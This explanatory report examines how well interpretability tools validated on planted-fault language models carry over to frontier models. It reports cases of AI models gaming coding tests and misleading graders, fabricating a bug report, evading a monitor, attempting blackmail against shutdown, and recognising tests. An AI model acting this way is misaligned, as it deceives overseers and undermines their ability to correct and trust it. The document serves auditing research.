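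The study used seven training recipes. Six finetuned a finished model on documents, example conversations or pairs of better and worse responses, with or without unrelated data. The seventh altered some of the response pairs in a model's original training and reran that stage, which is closer to how a company might introduce a fault by accident. The researchers also trained "students", fresh models of a different family that learned only from a planted model's answers. For almost all the planted models, they kept the rate of the behaviour within 6 percentage points of the rate the seventh recipe produced, and they matched students to their teachers in a similar way.

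An investigator then tried to identify the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers about prompts that had nothing to do with it.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success |
|---|---|
| All seven recipes | 41.1% |
| The seventh recipe alone | 10.8% |
| As a student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| As a student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| As a student of a model trained on response pairs | 5.6% |

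An activation oracle could therefore look fairly good or almost useless, depending on a choice that has little to do with the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that finetuning data often have an unnatural style, which makes the planted behaviour easier to read. A student is trained only on the teacher's answers, which express the behaviour in the teacher's ordinary style. AuditBench had also found large differences between training methods, but it had not matched its models for how often they showed the behaviour.

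With the rate held constant, mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on one of the model families, it lowered success substantially in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This fits the suspicion that some of the earlier drop came from weaker planting, though the two studies also differ in their planted behaviours and methods. Diluting the finetuning data may not be enough to make the test realistic.

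None of these models shows how readable a naturally arising fault would be. The seventh recipe is more realistic than the others, but people still decided what it should teach. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect, but have not tested this.

### Labelling deception

When researchers plant a preference for Italian food in a model, they know what a detector should find. A deception detector is harder to test, because deception depends on what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

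They borrow a distinction from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model finetuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Anthropic's sleeper agents, on which probes did so well, are perhaps like the opossum too. A detector could do well on such models and miss deception that resembles the bluff, or the reverse.

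To test whether an animal is being deceptive, an experimenter can change what its target seems to believe. If a dog whines to go out, plays in the garden instead of relieving itself, and keeps doing this with an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably merely learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can change a model's situation far more easily, by editing the prompt, but the edit may also change what the model believes or lead it to role-play.

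Smith and colleagues describe two cases in which a test might count a model's answer as a lie, though it may not be one. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. They think the prompt had changed the model's belief about itself. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent guarding classified documents and hiding a security breach from the president. It assured him that all was well, and added descriptions of its rigid posture and expressionless face. MASK would label the answer dishonest, although it reads like an exercise in writing fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

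Researchers who finetune a model to make false statements know which statements those are, but they still have to find out whether the model believes them, using the same tests as for any other model. They could instead rely on cases where the model states its intention to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. But this would test a detector only on deception that the model puts into words, which a person could often catch by reading.

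Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception. But they argue that nobody can currently show that it does, and that a company would want good evidence before acting on an alarm, for example by halting a model's deployment.

### Cheating and censorship

Researchers can get closer to natural cases by reproducing the conditions that might cause a fault and seeing what the model learns. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic taught models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. For instance, a model could end the test program early with a signal that everything had passed. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

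Researchers planted the knowledge of the cheats in these models, and the rewards encouraged their use, but nobody trained the models on the wider misbehaviour. This makes them better stand-ins for a model that goes wrong by accident. Researchers can count how often the models misbehave, but they have no design describing what the models learned, so an interpretability method has a less definite answer to find. The effect may also depend on the details of training. When researchers repeated the experiment with open models, most learned to cheat, at least when the prompt described the cheats, but the misbehaviour elsewhere was inconsistent.

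Censored language models provide test cases that safety researchers did not create. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, then counted how many of those facts each elicitation technique drew from the censored models.

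Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26 per cent of the facts when asked each question ten times in the ordinary way. After finetuning on examples of honesty about other subjects, it revealed 73 per cent. The finetuning data did not contain the facts, so they must already have been stored in the model. Having a model continue plain text outside the chat format also worked well, as did putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt. These two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

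Two techniques that had helped expose planted secrets did badly. Having the Qwen models write the user's side of a conversation produced less honest text than asking them directly. SAEs mostly showed features tied to words already in the prompt. But the first failure may have little to do with whether someone planted the secret. The smaller Qwen model tended to stop after a few words when writing the user's turn, while the larger one went on to write the assistant's answer, which was usually censored.

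Censorship is also natural only in a limited sense, because the developers deliberately trained their models to avoid these subjects, although not to give auditors something to find. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the models often answered with falsehoods rather than ones they always refused, so their results don't measure censorship in general.

### Tools on behaviour that nobody planted

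Many odd things that models do are accidents of training, and their causes can be checked by experiment. In one example, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing a function, randomNum, whose two inputs were named max and min. The model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs were renamed a and b.

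Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds such behaviours in real conversations and edits the prompts to see which changes make the behaviours disappear. They then gave another agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed the rate by 15 points or less.

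The agent could also consult a tool that reads activations. The three tools tested were activation oracles, SAEs, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. Researchers had used all three successfully on models with planted behaviours, but none improved the agent's predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents based on models from three companies.

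Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they show up as something out of place. If a model is hiding the word "leaf", the tool may report leaves at the start of the model's answer, even though the conversation never mentioned them. When the cause is a name in a piece of code, the agent can already see the name but needs to know that it caused the mistake. The tools rarely supplied that link. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one thing caused another for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

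This is evidence that success on planted models can fail to carry over to behaviours that training produces, but the two sets of results come from different tasks. Karvonen and colleagues took the planted results from earlier work, where investigators had to discover an unknown behaviour. Their own agent already knew the behaviour and had to predict the effect of an edit, and a capable reader may be able to do much of that without the tools. A fairer comparison would set the same task for both kinds of behaviour. For instance, researchers could plant a tendency to be misled by the names of inputs and see whether the tools helped.

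Minder and colleagues come closer, because they applied one method to both narrow finetuning and chat tuning and found a strong trace only after narrow finetuning. However, chat tuning is not a fault, so this result shows how training affects the trace but not how well the method would find a natural fault.

### The defence of planted models

The main argument for planted models is that they give researchers control. Szablewski and colleagues had to make dozens of models that showed the same behaviours at similar rates in order to show that readability depends on training. Nobody could collect such a set from models whose behaviours arose by accident in ordinary training.

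Researchers can also make planted models progressively harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their copy of Anthropic's auditing-game model after each stage of training. It readily confessed to its objective until they trained it to resist questioning, so a laboratory could try a new technique on the easy version before moving to the hard one. Sheshadri and colleagues also argue that the objective is realistic because the same fault contributes to flattery of users in real systems.

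A method that fails on a planted model is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere if the planted case is easier in the ways that matter to the method. For example, if a method that compares activations cannot find a constant shift from narrow finetuning, there is little reason to expect it to find a rarer and weaker change.

But a planted behaviour can also be harder to uncover than a natural one. After the copy of the auditing-game model was trained to conceal its objective, having it continue plain text almost never revealed that objective. On the censored Chinese models, plain-text continuation was among the best techniques. The prompts differed, so the two tests aren't exactly comparable, but an auditor who dropped the approach after the first test would have missed a technique that worked on several widely used models. The students that learned from preference-trained teachers may be another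 example, but nobody knows whether natural faults are as hard to read as theirs.

A method may also fail because of how the test object was made. For example, the small gradients in InterpBench's networks may have put methods that depend on gradients at a disadvantage. The inventor of a failed method can therefore object that the test was unlike the real target, as Weber did about electrical pulses. Researchers can check some of these objections by planting the behaviour in a different way and testing the method again.

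### Where the resemblance matters

How a model acquired a behaviour matters, but researchers can't reproduce the training that caused a fault they have not yet found. They can check whether planting a behaviour has made the model abnormal in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes testing whether a planted model shows the behaviour, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and activations still look natural. In the paper's models, which had demographic biases in clinical reasoning, training on pairs of responses kept the model closer to the original than ordinary finetuning did.

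Planted and trained behaviours may also differ in how widely they are spread through the model. A method that looks for one direction in one layer suits the traces of narrow finetuning, and may miss a behaviour that depends on many components working together. But broad training doesn't always spread a behaviour widely. Companies train chat models to refuse many kinds of harmful request, yet Casademunt and colleagues note that erasing a single direction in the activations is very effective at stopping these refusals. Researchers therefore have to measure how widely a fault is spread, because they can't infer it from how varied the training data were.

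Model size matters partly because small models may not be capable of the more sophisticated faults that worry auditors. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about 1 billion parameters and harmless quirks. The training methods that produced the most readable models sometimes differed between their two model families, even though the families were nearly the same size. The traces that Minder and colleagues found appeared in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they are not limited to the smallest models. Size can also change what a test measures. Smith and colleagues found that larger and newer models generally rated the MASK scenarios as less plausible, which makes play-acting a more likely explanation for their answers.

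A model that reveals its planted belief when asked is too easy a test. Training it to deny the belief makes the test more realistic, but researchers can then no longer tell from its denials whether they planted the belief successfully. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is a woman may give different advice even if it never states the belief. The held-out biases in Anthropic's auditing game served a similar purpose.

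Concealment can also be partial. The larger Qwen model gave false answers about censored subjects. But when Casademunt and colleagues presented those answers as another model's, it judged their accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did.

A model can learn to conceal something without any examples of concealment. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to assess loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have worked out how to evade the monitor or just acquired a habit that earned more reward, and its summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

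## From planted cases to frontier models

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers tried several interpretability tools on it. In the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic describes experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical ways of investigating behaviour. Nobody had planted anything in this model for the tools to find, so there was no known answer to compare the readings with. Any conclusion about such a model depends on an inference from cases where there was one:

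1. The tool finds planted structure at a measured rate, and raises false alarms on clean models at a measured rate.
2. The production model resembles the planted cases in every respect that affects the tool.
3. The production model's size, its training and its possible awareness of being tested do not change how the tool behaves.
4. So a reading on the production model means roughly what the same reading meant on the planted ones.

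The similarity premise already covers size, training and test awareness, but they deserve a separate line because frontier models nearly always differ from the usual test objects in these ways.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes every other result harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025, often recognised tests and sometimes said so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers how the model's internal representations changed during training and the effects of inhibiting those linked to test awareness.

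According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, certain features became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests influenced some of the model's behaviour even when the model didn't mention being tested. Transformer adds that with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

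This conclusion did not rely much on planted cases, because the researchers changed the production model and watched what happened. They still had to decide what the features represented, and a feature for anything artificial or fictional might respond to the same emails as a feature for being tested.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to the same model with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. To build the lens, the researchers measured how a tiny change in one layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 passages of text, which gave one matrix J for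 each layer. Applying the lens to an activation h means calculating

softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every item in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Averaging matters because in any one passage an activation may favour a word for reasons peculiar to that passage.

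The researchers tested the lens on two models with planted faults and compared each with a clean baseline. One model came from a study in which Anthropic rewarded cheating on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers made the reply begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the lens's top ten. These words appeared often for the cheating model and almost never for the baseline.

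The other was the auditing-game model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the baseline on any prompt.

The clean baselines make this a better test than many in earlier sections, but the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" in a list that also contained "AI", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". In the cheating model, the suspicious words were already common after training on documents about cheating, before any rewards, so they may partly reflect the documents' subject. They became more common after the rewards and less common after safety training, which suggests they also reflect the model's disposition to cheat.

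Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens on production models. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" on the emails about the affair and "survival" on the announcement of the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments like these, such as "scenario" and "simulation", and collected 30 replies to each of six versions of the test.

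| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that called the situation a test | 71% | 3% |
| Replies that attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

They concluded that recognising the test was only one cause of the model's good behaviour, since the model still refused in most replies and gave ethical reasons. Removing the directions may also have affected more than test awareness, because the list included "sham" and the fragment "fals", and a model might need those directions to judge any kind of deceit.

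In other production cases, the lens added detail to behaviour that was already visible. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it planned to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add". The fabrication was visible in the transcript, so this case is a useful check on the lens but not an example of it finding something hidden.

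Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as a low-compute way to flag transcripts for review, but do not claim it is sufficient for monitoring. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings. It might also miss an undesirable behavior that training has made automatic.

Their experiments give some support to the premise about recovery, though from only two planted models. The blackmail experiment also supports the premise about size and training, because removing what the lens had identified in a large production model changed the model's behaviour as expected. The idea that a fault nobody planted would leave a similar trace has much less support.

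### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the NLA from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, receives only z and produces R(z), a reconstruction of h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, ‖h − R(z)‖².

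The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if every guess is exact. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions missed 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, and a rare fault could be in the missing part.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The descriptions still contained invented details, such as a historical source that a passage about Korean history never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they described a passage's general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several positions. The researchers therefore read descriptions mainly for their themes.

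They could check claims about the text against the passages. They had no such check on claims about what the model was thinking, so claims about the text in effect serve as a proxy for them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the NLA on the auditing-game model. AI agents with the NLA were better at identifying the cause of the model's odd habits than agents without it, except when the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents. Agents with the NLA sometimes succeeded without access to any training data, which had been crucial to the human teams. The NLA had been trained only on generic text, but SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help.

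The test covered only one planted objective, however many times the agents ran, and like the earlier auditing games it could not measure false alarms. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but makes the result hard to compare with earlier ones.

Success also depended on the layer. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the belief about reward models. One that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the belief that connected them. In the paper's tests of how informative NLA descriptions are, the NLA for Opus 4.6 also read a layer two-thirds of the way through. The best layer may differ between models, but the successful planted test doesn't directly cover reading Opus 4.6 at that depth.

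### What NLAs found in production models

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case the prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

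During its audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and added a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model had not mentioned in its output.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random positions from the model's replies in each transcript, and counted the model as aware if the description at any of them referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, both conversations about designing evaluations.

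Nobody knows what the model believed in these transcripts, so the researchers changed the situation and checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. They concluded that NLAs can detect unspoken test awareness, but they warn that a reading of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20 per cent of the time.

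In the blackmail test, though, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested. Sampling partly explains this. If the remark takes up 1 per cent of a reply, a sample of 50 random positions will miss it about 60 per cent of the time. But even the descriptions right beside the remark contained no mention of a test, so an NLA can miss something the model is in the middle of writing.

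The researchers varied test awareness in a frontier model, so this work addresses the worry about size and test awareness more directly than most. The readings tended to move in the right direction, but the results don't show how often the tool misses something.

### Two illustrative calculations

None of these uses comes with both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate across many kinds of hidden fault, so the figures below are invented. Suppose a tool finds 90 per cent of planted objectives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, and that these rates also hold for production models. If 1 in 100 production models has a hidden objective, then out of 10,000 models the tool correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged models have a hidden objective.

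The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities. In the last column, the tool misses 80 per cent of the objectives that arise in ordinary training, instead of 10 per cent.

| Probability before the search | After a positive reading | After a null result | After a null result, if the tool misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 46% |

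A null result cuts a 10 per cent risk of a fault to about 1 per cent if the tool detects real faults as well as it detects planted ones. If the tool is much worse on real faults, the same result barely lowers the risk, and an investigator cannot tell from the result alone which case applies.

The number of planted cases limits how low a miss rate a test can establish. Suppose a tool finds the planted objective in all 14 models that researchers try. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of 14 successes in a row is (1 − m)¹⁴. This chance falls to 5 per cent when m is about 19 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the tool could still miss nearly one objective in five. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 cases without a miss. Two successes out of two, roughly the record of the Jacobian lens on planted models, would allow a miss rate of up to 78 per cent.

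Even these limits apply only if the planted cases are a random sample of the faults that people fear. They are not, because researchers choose objectives that they can describe and know how to train into a model. A tool may also be responding to traces of the finetuning, so 14 models made by the same recipe may provide little more evidence than one.

### Checking a positive reading

A 15 per cent chance of a hidden objective is a reason to investigate, and a positive reading usually gives the investigator something to check. To investigate the Russian replies, the researchers could change a word in the prompt and search the training data. Either check could have counted against their explanation, and neither depended on the NLA's error rate.

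Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also intervened on the model by editing an NLA's description, running the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Replacing the rabbit with a mouse and editing related words changed the rhyme about half the time. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may only have made that word more likely, without changing any plan.

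Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd numbers became more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit didn't introduce an odd number, so the result is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

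A second method can help when a positive reading has more than one interpretation. In one test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

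They checked with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that the model had worked out its answer before calling the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. An auditor who had only the word "deception" to go on would have reported something much more alarming.

A second tool adds more evidence if its errors are independent of the first tool's, as with Hacking's microscopes. With the same invented error rates, positive readings from two independent tools would raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 77 per cent. If the second tool also flagged half of the clean models that the first had wrongly flagged, the probability would rise to only about 25 per cent.

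### Relying on a null result

A null result is evidence of safety only if the tool would probably have found a fault if there was one, which calibration is supposed to establish. A positive result also relies on calibration at first, but investigators can then collect evidence that doesn't depend on it by editing or removing what the tool found, or tracing it back to the training data. They can't do this with a null result because it doesn't identify anything to investigate.

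The Jacobian lens showed no suspicious words in the cheating model on requests unrelated to coding, at any stage of training. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with the model's misbehaviour being specific to coding. An auditor who used the lens only on ordinary conversations would therefore have missed a known fault.

Compute also limits how much of a transcript auditors can examine. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every position of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Production audits often involve longer transcripts, and a null result then covers only the parts that auditors chose to examine.

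A model may recognise an audit as a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In the blackmail experiment, if the 180 replies without blackmail were a random sample, they would put the true rate below about 1.7 per cent, but only for a model that could recognise the test. With the directions for test awareness removed, the rate was 7 per cent.

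Combining several null results helps less if the tools tend to miss the same faults. Two independent tools that each miss 10 per cent of faults would both miss only 1 per cent. But the Jacobian lens and NLAs both express activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a backdoored model may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other methods can detect the trigger. Both tools could miss a fault of that kind.

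Auditors can make a null result more informative by planting a fault in a copy of the production model and checking that the tool finds it. The copy would have the same size and nearly the same training, but the fault would still be one that somebody chose.

### Disagreement about safety claims

Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. This is one of the main reasons to want evidence from inside a model. But they think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing such failures, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on these methods.

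The release of Sonnet 4.5 prompted such an argument. *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports Anthropic's view that the model's test awareness did not undermine the evidence that it was highly safe. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, agreed that test awareness was probably not the main reason for the model's better results. Its behaviour had also improved in some tests where it lacked the context to tell that it was being tested. But he thought that test awareness had affected results in many places, including some that the system card did not discuss, and he was less confident than Anthropic that the problem was contained.

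*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* raises three objections to the evidence about a later model. It argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimated test awareness, and that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they were evaluating, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The commentary concludes that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it does not argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

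Interpretability tools can help with unwritten reasoning, since NLAs are designed to read it. But they are more vulnerable to the objection about shared assumptions, because Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that first trained the NLAs, each verbaliser began as a copy of the model it describes, and other Claude models graded many of the results. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions for test awareness by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the grader classified the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show that they accurately described the model.

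Anthropic's overall risk ratings draw on much more than interpretability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeated an earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.
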